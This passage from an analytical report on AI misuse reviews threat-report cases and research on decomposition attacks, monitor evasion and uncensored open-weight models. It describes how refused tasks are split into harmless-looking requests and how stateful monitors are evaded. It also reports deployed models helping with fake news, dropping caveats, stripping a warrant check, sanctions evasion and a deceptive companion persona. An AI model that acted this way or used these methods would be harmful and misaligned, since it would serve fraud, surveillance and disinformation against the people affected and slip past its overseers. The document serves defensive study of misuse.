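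The studio's standing instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange Anthropic sampled. The operation was a fraud because of what the studio told its customers and how it charged them, and Anthropic says neither was visible within a conversation. A companion app that openly tells its customers they are talking to software could send nearly the same requests.

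Claude did have some clues, though. The instructions barred the personas from ever revealing that they were automated. In a few of the sampled exchanges, including some in which the customer had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but continued in character. So it might have refused occasionally, but to refuse consistently, it would have needed to know things about the business that the studio had no reason to mention.

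The operator of a Russian influence campaign in the Central African Republic did meet a refusal. According to the same report, this Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to produce daily material for the station Radio Lengo Songo and told it to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories. Much of Claude's other work was administrative. It wrote job descriptions, contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and a scheme for scoring the staff's articles, which the operator used to decide whom to fire. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, the operator kept the weighting but gave it a neutral label.

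The operator wanted Claude to name real individuals as militants, to draw security action against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. If that kept the names off the air, the refusal may have mattered a great deal to those people. The refusal didn't slow the station, which broadcast the operation's content every day. Anthropic found the account after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group that founded the station.

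### What people did after a refusal

In four other operations described by Anthropic, Claude refused some requests, but the same people still got substantial help.

| Operation | What Claude refused | What the operators still got |
|---|---|---|
| Platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia | Several requests, including work on a dossier it identified as political defamation | Further work towards the same capability, in sanitised wording |
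| User linked to China's police | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | After more prompting, guidance that named ten private citizens as targets |
| Attempt to recruit informants on Uyghur units in Syria | Covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas | Recruitment messages in Syrian Arabic and live translation of the replies |
| Two Iranian surveillance units | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Much of their software, including a browser extension that harvested identities |

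The Malaysian and Chinese police cases come closest to the textbook jailbreak, in which a model refuses a request and then complies when it is reworded. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts, so it is unclear whether the new wording disguised the original request or the operators settled for something milder. In the Syrian and Iranian cases, people seem to have got help mostly by asking for a different kind of work, such as a browser extension, which Claude treated as a programming job.

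Anthropic gives a refusal rate for one operation, in which Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that was writing malware. Claude refused less consistently when the group divided the work into pieces. The rate covers only one group and only the requests that were easiest to recognise.

People can also take a refused project elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

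OpenAI found posts online that matched the status report. They had almost no audience, and the videos on one YouTube channel had at most four views each. The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning but evidently didn't stop the campaign. Social media platforms probably did more to limit its results, since the user reported that they removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The later request for editing revealed the campaign to OpenAI.

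### Requests that needed no disguise

The scammers in the same OpenAI report used ChatGPT largely for routine work. One network, probably based in Cambodia, posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. It used ChatGPT to write advertisements, to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to produce daily reports listing how much money to extract from each victim. Another group pretended to be lawyers who could recover money from earlier scams, and mostly used ChatGPT to translate its messages. A real law firm with foreign clients would send many of the same requests. OpenAI describes no jailbreak in either case.

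Later examples are similar. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers influence accounts that asked for code to automate logins and for help extracting usernames and formatting data for worksheets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had likewise found that people were adding AI to existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. In such operations the model often does clerical work, which rarely looks dangerous. Anthropic makes the same point about a Russian procurement operation whose requests each seemed mundane.

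A Kenyan case shows that the wording of a request can reveal little about its purpose. Someone used Claude to write tweets in batches of exactly 50, praising the energy minister and attacking the opposition, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. The same person used the identical template to advertise retail brands. A model that refused every request of this form would refuse a lot of marketing. Perhaps it should, since fake customers are deceptive too, but that would change what the rules allow rather than improve the defence against jailbreaks.

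But some of the undisguised requests that went through looked harmful. In Bangladesh, one person ran a program called "fake_news_3.py" that asked Claude for 15 headlines and three detailed false stories at a time. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, and Anthropic mentions no refusal. In a Russian state-media operation, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present the claims as confirmed. In Mali, a consultant had Claude build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards, and asked it to remove the warrant requirement from the part that writes reports on individual phone numbers.

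In these cases, the requests broke Anthropic's rules, but the model didn't refuse them and nobody seems to have needed a trick. They were neither jailbreaks nor permitted requests, so a count with only those two categories would have no place for them. They also need a different remedy from jailbreaks, because making a model harder to trick does nothing about requests it doesn't recognise as prohibited.

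### What the records leave out

A company sees only what happens on its own platform. The dating-app studio used other companies' models to edit photos and suggest replies to its human workers. The user who targeted Takaichi described an operation that ran Chinese models on its own machines. If one provider refuses a request and another model then does the work, the first provider may record a successful refusal without knowing that the work was done. Someone who runs an uncensored model at home from the start leaves no record with any provider.

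The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. This selection favours spies and large criminal networks over someone like Ray, the hypothetical fraudster with his payment reminders. The analysis of 832 accounts is broader, but it includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours people who used Claude heavily or were open about what they were doing.

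Before any of this, someone has to notice the activity. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Outside tips can expose people whose prompts looked innocent. The Kenyan investigation began with a tip from OpenAI, and the one in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp. Without a tip, a company depends largely on its own tools, which may be much better at finding some routes to misuse than others.

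If a provider catches jailbreakers at a different rate from other misusers, its records can greatly misstate how common jailbreaks are. Suppose that 100 people misuse a model, 20 of them with a jailbreak and 80 with requests it permits, so the true share of jailbreakers is 20%. If the provider catches half of the jailbreakers, because their refused attempts attract attention, but only a tenth of the others, it will ban ten jailbreakers and eight others, and jailbreaks will appear in 56% of its cases. If instead the jailbreaks get past the monitoring as well as the model's refusals, and the provider catches a tenth of the jailbreakers and half of the others, it will ban two jailbreakers and 40 others, and jailbreaks will appear in only 5% of its cases.

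Nobody has published the detection rates needed to correct for this. In some cases the provider may not have the conversations. For instance, one platform in Anthropic's biological cases used a service that retained no data.

The records also understate what refusals achieve. Someone who asks for help with a fraud, is refused and gives up has done nothing that a threat report would describe, so the published cases come mostly from people who kept going. The number who gave up could be very large or very small.

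### Is there a percentage?

No source here supports a figure for the share of misuse that needed a jailbreak. Adding up the published case studies wouldn't produce one, because the companies picked them for being unusual.

It is also harder to establish that someone needed a jailbreak than that they used one. The user linked to China's police got his list of targets by prompting again after a refusal. He might not have needed that jailbreak, because splitting up the request or using a model without safeguards might have produced the same list. Someone would have to try those other routes to find out, and none of the threat reports describes such a test.

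A provider could produce a more modest figure by drawing a random sample of the accounts it bans and recording, for each one, whether the model refused anything and what the person did next. The result would apply only to people who got caught on one company's platform, but it would be the first of its kind. Anthropic has already sorted the activity of 832 accounts into 482 hacking techniques, so recording refusals and what followed them seems a reasonable addition.

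## Can a harmful project be built from requests that each look harmless?

In experiments, it can. By splitting a task into requests that each look harmless, researchers have repeatedly got guarded models, including some released in 2026, to do work they would otherwise refuse. On some models that refuse almost all harmful requests, splitting worked much better than standard jailbreaks. Most of the experiments use exam questions, short programs and simulated office systems, so they are weaker evidence about long projects in the physical world.

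People split up harmful projects long before AI. Anthropic mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them assumed they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal.

### What counts as decomposition

The basic definition, that the requests together accomplish a harmful goal and no single one does, is too loose for an experiment, because it includes projects the attacker could have finished without the guarded model. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, use a stricter version. A task qualifies only if it meets these conditions:

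- The guarded model refuses the task when someone asks for it outright.
- The model that the attacker runs on his own machine can't do the task alone.
- The attacker's model can split the task into several requests, each of which a filter should allow if it sees nothing else.
- No single answer completes the task, but the answers together do.

The condition about the attacker's own model makes uplift part of the definition. Ray's fraudulent letters don't meet this condition because an uncensored model could write them without help. The condition about filters depends on someone's judgement of what a filter should allow, and in practice guarded models refuse some of the individual requests.

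### A capable model that refuses and a weak one that doesn't

A model can contribute to harm without giving a harmful answer because many harmful tasks have a hard part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) gave the hard part to a capable model with strong refusals and the harmful part to a weaker model that rarely refuses. A developer who tested only the capable model would find nothing wrong with its answers.

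The capable models were three versions of Claude 3 and the image generator DALL-E 3. The weak ones were open-weight models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B for text and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for images.

For two of the four tasks, the researchers divided the work by hand. For insecure code, Claude wrote an ordinary program and the weak model then added a specified vulnerability. The test covered 100 programs with three vulnerabilities each. For explicit images, DALL-E 3 drew a clothed person in a scene and Stable Diffusion edited the picture.

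The other two tasks, writing hacking scripts and manipulative tweets, are harder to divide by hand, so the weak model proposed three related but harmless problems for Claude to solve. It then used Claude's solutions as worked examples, rather than as parts of the finished product, when it attempted the original task.

The table shows how often each model succeeded alone and how often the pair did. The "alone" figure comes from the better of two attempts, one where the model got the whole task at once and one where it did every part of a split task itself.

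| Task | Weak model alone | Capable model alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, Llama 2 70B with Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Insecure code, Mistral 7B with Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Insecure code, Mixtral 8x7B with Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Explicit images, everyday activities | 4% | 0% | 14% |
| Explicit images, unrealistic settings | 2% | 0% | 30% |
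| Explicit images, yoga on a beach | 12% | 1% | 54% |
| Hacking scripts, Mixtral 8x7B with Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

GPT-4 simulated the tweets' readers. Pairing the models improved success by 5% when the tweets targeted one reader and by 33% when the same tweets had to work on two.

The best-known result, 43% against about 3%, comes from the pair that gained most. Mixtral gained only six percentage points on the same task. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked, which is cheaper than hiring security experts but less reliable, though its mistakes would have to heavily favor the pair to produce a gap of 40 points. Jones and colleagues didn't try hard to jailbreak Claude, and they acknowledge that a strong jailbreak might have beaten the pair on some tasks.

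### How safe-looking answers leak information

Someone can get forbidden knowledge from a model without making it produce a forbidden text. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "security adversary", who tries to force a particular forbidden output, from an "inferential adversary", who tries to work out a forbidden answer from whatever the model will say. A jailbreaker is a security adversary, whose attempts each succeed or fail, while an inferential adversary can make partial progress with every answer.

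To measure that progress, they use multiple-choice questions and record how much probability the attacker's own model gives to the correct answer before and after it questions the guarded model. The leakage is

$$\text{IIL} = p_{\text{after}} \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's belief in the correct answer grew, and the factor in front gives more weight to growth that leaves the attacker confident. If the probability rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 1.98, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only 0.02 because the attacker still doesn't believe the correct answer. On one question about a dangerous bacterium, the attacker's model went from 10% to 98.5% confidence in the correct answer after three factual questions about the organism's genes, a leakage of about 2.25.

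The test used 744 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, all of which safety filters flagged when they were asked directly. For each question, small open-weight models asked models of around 70 billion parameters up to six sub-questions, with filters checking both the sub-questions and the answers. On average, this method leaked more information than PAIR, a standard jailbreak method in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies, and it set off the filters less often. It also worked on a version of Llama that had undergone training meant to remove hazardous knowledge.

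But splitting doesn't work on every question. Some sub-questions left out context that the guarded model needed. Others repeated the original question, because a question about a single fact, such as a toxic dose, can't be broken into parts. Choosing among listed answers is also much easier than carrying out a project. And the experts who reviewed the questions didn't consider them explicitly dangerous.

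A provider could in principle limit leakage by making answers vaguer or less reliable. Glukhov and colleagues work out how much such a limit would restrict each answer. Suppose that no answer may leak more than $\varepsilon$ in expectation, whatever the attacker asks and already believes. Then $k$ answers from separate conversations can leak up to $k\varepsilon$, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. If that term is zero and the provider wants to keep total leakage to at most 1 for someone who can ask 100 questions, each answer may leak at most 0.01. Everyone gets the same restricted answers, because the provider can't tell who will go on to ask 100 questions.

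How much an honest user loses depends on what they want to know. The information they can gain from an answer is at most

$$\varepsilon + \inf_{q,\,p_{\text{adv}}} \big( H_q + J_q \big).$$

Here $q$ is a malicious question and $p_{\text{adv}}$ is what an attacker already believes about it. $H_q$ is how uncertain someone who knew the answer to $q$ would still be about the honest user's question, and $J_q$ is the information the model's response gives in favour of harmless answers to $q$. The bound uses the malicious question and attacker that make the sum smallest. If a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker need the same fact, $H_q$ is zero, and the researcher can learn little more than $\varepsilon$ unless the response also steers the weapon maker towards something harmless. Someone who wants help with French verbs needn't lose much. The theorem doesn't establish how many people are in the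 researcher's position, but there are probably many in biology and cybersecurity.

### Decomposition against jailbreaks

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, compared the two kinds of attack on the same questions. Their attacker runs a weak, unguarded model on his own machine and can also query a strong, guarded one. The provider can see everything he sends from his account and block him. If $r_{\text{attack}}(T)$ is the share of a set of harmful tasks $T$ that the attack completes correctly, and $r_{\text{weak}}(T)$ is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly, the uplift is

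$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T).$$

To measure this, researchers need questions that weak models get wrong, guarded models refuse, and strong models without refusals get right. Such questions are rare. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading collection on hazardous knowledge, so researchers couldn't use it to test whether an attack got past a refusal. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 variants that were more harmful and kept the 50 biology questions that passed every filter, along with some on cybersecurity.

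The table gives the share of the biology questions each approach answered correctly. It shows the best of four jailbreak methods and the better of two versions of decomposition, with a limit of twelve calls to the guarded model per question.

| Guarded model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
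| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

Decomposition worked clearly better than jailbreaking on o3 and GPT-5, about as well on GPT-4o and the two Claude models, and somewhat worse on o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions anyway. GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks best. If each question has four options, like those in the original collection, guessing would score 25%. On GPT-5, the best jailbreak did worse than that, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, while decomposition did about 26 points better.

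GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions, so evidently many of them didn't look harmless enough. The attack still worked because the attacker's model could often choose the right option from an incomplete set of answers. The same refusals would be a bigger obstacle to a project that needs every piece, such as a program with six essential functions.

### How far a detector with a memory helped

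Brown and colleagues also tested how easily a provider could spot the attacks. They report AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on single jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on single pieces of split questions. After further training on examples of these same attacks, its scores rose to 0.89 and 0.76.

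A stateful monitor stores a user's earlier requests and evaluates them together. The simplest version rereads only the most recent requests, so an attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless ones to push the suspicious ones out of its memory. Brown and colleagues instead used the trained classifier to score every request and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious, however old they were. A second model read that list and decided whether to block the user.

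With Llama Guard as the second model, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With the larger Llama-3-70B, it rose from 0.71 on single pieces to 0.86. Even then, a randomly chosen honest user looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen attacker about one time in seven. An attacker who mixed in many innocent requests also caused far more false alarms, even with the improved memory.

The detector's task was hard because the harmless examples were also pieces of questions about hazardous subjects. Most chatbot users never ask about such subjects, so they would be easier for a provider to clear. But the test also made detection easier by assuming that the attacker would send everything from one account. Sun and colleagues study attackers who spread their requests across accounts. Monitors that process an agent's whole session have more information than a list of requests provides, but they too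 can only connect the pieces they have access to.

### Tests on newer models

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven agents, including ones running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3. The agents worked in a simulated company with databases, file storage and a chat system. The 253 harmful tasks included falsifying audit records and tampering with invoices. GPT-4o split each task into about six requests. The agent received each request in a fresh conversation, but its changes to the company's systems remained.

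Six of the seven agents refused between 88% and 96% of the whole tasks but refused any part of only 6% to 17% of the split ones. Splitting the tasks raised their rate of complete success from under 3% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused fewer of the whole tasks, and its success rate rose from 16% to 32%. When a split attack failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake.

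When attacks were split into harmless-looking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer of them than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the transcripts and attributed this to overthinking, so it isn't evidence that the newer models recognised the attacks. Safety classifiers judged about 97% of the individual requests harmless. However, the splitting method also disguised some harmful details by putting them in files and referring to them indirectly, so the fall in refusals doesn't measure the effect of splitting alone.

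*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a more capable model gives an attacker more useful pieces. An uncensored model turned each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions and later combined the answers. The researchers varied only the model that answered the questions, and panels of AI judges compared the results. In both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, answers from larger models generally combined into something more useful for the harmful goal.

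They also prove a bound that fits this result. Let $R$ be the chance that $k$ answers from a model combine into something forbidden, and $R^*$ the same chance if the answers came straight from the distribution that the model learned to imitate. Let $\Delta$ be the model's average excess loss per answer, which measures how imperfect the imitation is. Then

$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{k\Delta/2}.$$

As models improve, $\Delta$ shrinks and the risk must get closer to $R^*$, which may be high if the training data contain the scattered ingredients of something dangerous. The bound is loose, though. With five questions, it gives no information once $\Delta$ reaches 0.4, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Small errors over a long answer could easily add up to a $\Delta$ of 0.4.

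Refusing individual questions did seem to help when the refusal was complete, but a partial refusal can still give the attacker the piece he wanted. DeepSeek's model refused 11% of the questions outright, the highest rate in the study, and its combined answers were comparatively harmless. GPT-5.2 refused under 2% outright and another 19% in part, and its combined answers were still among the more useful.

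### A procurement manager's requests

Outside a laboratory, the parts of a harmful project can look ordinary, as in the Russian procurement operation described in Anthropic's September 2026 report. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for goods with both civilian and military uses, including German-made magnetometers, several thousand solar wafers of the kind used in space, and oxygen systems for aircrew. Some of the customers were Russian government bodies and defence firms.

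Claude searched for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, drafted requests for quotes in three languages, wrote tender specifications and worked out the mark-ups along the route. It also used browser automation to collect prices for about 40 items per tender. Import firms do all of this every day. The emails described the buyer as an unnamed research organisation, so the suppliers saw little of the plan either.

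But this case doesn't fully fit Sun and colleagues' definition of decomposition, which requires that the guarded model refuse the whole task. The manager also had Claude write briefings for his director that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls and called the country on the route a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". Anthropic mentions no refusal, so Claude apparently helped even though he had told it the plan. He seems to have sent small requests because procurement consists of small jobs.

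The case is therefore good evidence that mundane requests can add up to something harmful, but weak evidence that people split up their work to avoid refusals. The 2025 espionage campaign is better evidence of that. The case also shows that a person who needs to explain a project to his boss may put the whole plan in writing. Anthropic banned the account, but doesn't say whether the account was discovered through the briefings.

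### Does splitting a project take an expert?

If only a specialist can divide a dangerous project into the right questions, decomposition mainly helps the people who need help least. Some research does rely on specialists to make this division. In *Magnet* (2026), a study of how to detect misuse across sessions, an expert lists the sub-tasks, and fresh pairs of agents carry them out.

In other experiments, a model did the splitting. Sun and colleagues gave 491 harmful programming tasks to an open-weight Qwen model whose refusals had been removed. It produced a usable plan for every task, and in 262 cases (53%) the guarded service's answers ran correctly and fitted together into a working whole. The model got one attempt and couldn't revise its requests after seeing the answers. Brown and colleagues used a model with only 7 billion parameters to do the splitting. It improved after training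 on 700 examples of dividing up harmless general-knowledge questions, so a model can learn this skill without dangerous material.

These results make the expertise objection weak for software, but the tasks were easier to split than real projects would be. Each of Sun and colleagues' tasks listed two to six required outputs, and the model wrote one request for each, so the task supplied much of the plan. Kothamasu and colleagues designed their tasks to be divisible. A program also either runs or doesn't, so even a novice can tell whether a piece is missing. Someone growing a virus may not find out for weeks that something went wrong, and may not know which of fifty steps caused it. For projects like that, knowing what to ask could still be the main obstacle, and none of these experiments tests whether it is.

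### Do harmless pieces add much?

The other objection, which is sometimes right, is that the attacker could probably have found each harmless piece elsewhere. Brown and colleagues open with the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. They treat these questions as decomposition, but a search engine could probably have answered much of what he asked, and their account doesn't show that he was trying to avoid a refusal.

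The experiments check what an attacker could do without the guarded model. Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model without refusals, which attempted all 253 and completed none. Brown and colleagues found that splitting made answers worse on questions the strong model would answer directly. So the gains on refused questions must come from what the strong model knows, not from splitting being a better way to think through a problem.

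These results depend on how weak the attacker's own model is. The Llama model in the agent tests has 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024, and an attacker in late 2026 can download far better ones. If the attacker's model scores 25% alone and decomposition raises this to 51%, the uplift is 26 points. If a better model scores 45% alone and the combined score stays at 51%, the uplift falls to six points. But the combined score may rise too, since Jones and colleagues generally got better results when they improved either model in the pair. A better local model can ask better questions and do more with the answers.

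Sun and colleagues' baseline is more demanding, because their attacker has a 2026 model with 35 billion parameters and they exclude any task that model can finish alone. But the model had a fixed budget for each attempt, and a patient attacker could let it keep trying. None of these studies measures how much a guarded model that answers only harmless-looking questions helps people who already have a strong uncensored model, a search engine and plenty of time. Liao and colleagues add that they can't say how common such attacks are, because they don't have the private usage logs.

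## What difference do models without safeguards make?

In the decomposition experiments, how much an attacker gained from a guarded model depended on how good his own model was. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now only months behind the best closed models. Safeguards on a closed model therefore matter most for tasks that open-weight models can't do yet.

### Why safeguards don't survive a download

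A developer can't monitor or ban someone who runs a model on their own computer, because the prompts never reach the developer. That person can also run the model without the developer's classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this loss of safeguards is permanent, because a developer can't update or withdraw copies it doesn't control.

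A downloaded model still refuses some requests because training builds refusals into its weights, but people can remove this behavior. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the firm 10a Labs, describes the main methods. One is to train the model further on example answers that contain no refusals. Another, called abliteration, is to find and suppress the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing.

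Removing a model's refusals used to take some knowledge of how models work internally. In late 2025, a new tool made it possible with a single command, and the number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent models from four open-weight families with their predecessors and concluded that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder.

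That paper released most of its altered models, arguing that comparable ones were already available. Comparable versions did exist for nine of the ten base models. For the tenth, people who want the altered versions need a Hugging Face account and are approved automatically, which records who they are but stops nobody. The argument is reasonable for adding another uncensored copy of a popular model, but it can't justify releasing the first one.

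### Uncensored models and the services built on them

10a Labs searched Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts and its models have since disappeared from the site, but other accounts and sites often host copies of the same originals, so a model usually remains available after one upload is removed.

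*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, counted 11,598 such models on Hugging Face by March 2025, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten account for at least 14% of the total. One person can download a model many times, and download counts don't show how the models were used. The two studies searched in different ways, so comparing their totals wouldn't show how fast the number of uncensored models is growing.

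Published software gives a better idea of what people want these models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful ends. General chatbots were the largest group, and many others were security tools or programs for processing documents. Criminals have little reason to publish their tools, so the malicious share of actual use could be quite different.

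The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, before the one-command tool appeared and while uncensored models were becoming easier to install. This suggests that inconvenience held people back more than a shortage of models did.

Someone who doesn't want to install anything can pay for a chatbot, such as those sold to criminals under the name WormGPT. It isn't clear from the name what the seller is running. Some services run an altered open-weight model on their own servers, and the model's developer can't switch them off. Others pass customers' requests to a mainstream model through resold or stolen accounts, which the model's provider can detect and ban. Counting both kinds together would overstate how much of the problem the big providers can't reach.

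The boundary between criminal and ordinary services is also unclear. Venice.ai, a commercial company, offers mainstream models such as Claude and GPT-5.4 alongside uncensored ones, including one it commissioned. 10a Labs found security tools, coding assistants and at least one WormGPT clone among 77 GitHub projects that use Venice.ai's service or the commissioned model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

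Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by the age of the closed models they match. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a Chinese model released in June 2026. Barry analysed its successor, GLM-5.3, for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), which gives the latest figure for hacking ability.

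| Measured by | Open-weight models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | Overall | 4 on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its own figures show open-weight models catching up. Barry used a different index, so his slightly larger figure doesn't mean they have lost ground again. A single release can also change the measured gap by months.

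The measured gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, on purpose or by accident. Z.ai placed its model GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that Z.ai couldn't have seen.

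AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, then four months old, on the short tasks, but on the long attack it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company. The open-weight models were cheaper. At list prices, a long run cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

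GLM-5.3 can already do serious damage. When developers of open-source software fix a security flaw, they often publish the fix before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser. The model identified the flaws and built working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks only required the victim to load a web page.

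The best closed models are still well ahead at this sort of work. CAISI tested how well models could build attacks on the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI ran the closed models without their outer safeguards, to measure ability rather than willingness. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also put that Chinese model significantly below the best closed models.

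All these figures are for large models that run on data-centre chips. Attackers can rent those chips, but Ray's laptop could only run a much smaller model, perhaps one with 3 to 8 billion parameters, like 41% of 10a Labs' collection. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. Ray could therefore be behind the frontier by twice as long as a well-funded group.

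### The gap in biology

Nobody seems to have measured nearly as carefully how many months open-weight models lag behind the frontier in dangerous biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, puts GLM-5.2 a few months behind in both biology and cyber. On a graduate-level exam in biology, chemistry and physics that CAISI used, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Opus 4.8. But all the leading models score above 90% on that exam, so it no longer distinguishes between them, and it doesn't test whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work.

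There is better evidence about which models will answer. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave 52 models 398 biology requests that the public shouldn't get help with, ten times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96% of them. No open-weight model refused even half, and the most permissive one answered 379 of the 398. Asking five more models raised the total only to 388, so a user would gain little by trying more than one.

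These results show that any one developer's refusals can do only so much to prevent misuse, but they don't show that dangerous help is already freely available. Marshall and colleagues checked whether an answer contained what the user had asked for, not whether it was correct or would work. They also cite a trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage at virology lab work, although so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed a real advantage.

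### What the gap means for safeguards on closed models

Suppose that a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and open-weight models gain it in July. A perfect safeguard on the closed model would keep the ability from attackers for six months. If they find a reliable jailbreak in March, the safeguard delays them by two months. After July, the safeguard makes little difference to a capable attacker, who can use an open-weight model instead.

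The July cut-off is less sharp in practice, because many people don't use the best tool for their purpose. The people behind the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse used Claude even though uncensored models were available. Many of them may have found Claude better or easier to use. Safeguards can still stop such people, or at least make them do more work, after an open-weight model has caught up.

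The value of a six-month delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. In cybersecurity, they have made good use of a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations before releasing models like it more widely, and that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A delay of the same length would probably be worth less in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing a program.

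### Two biology projects that used other models

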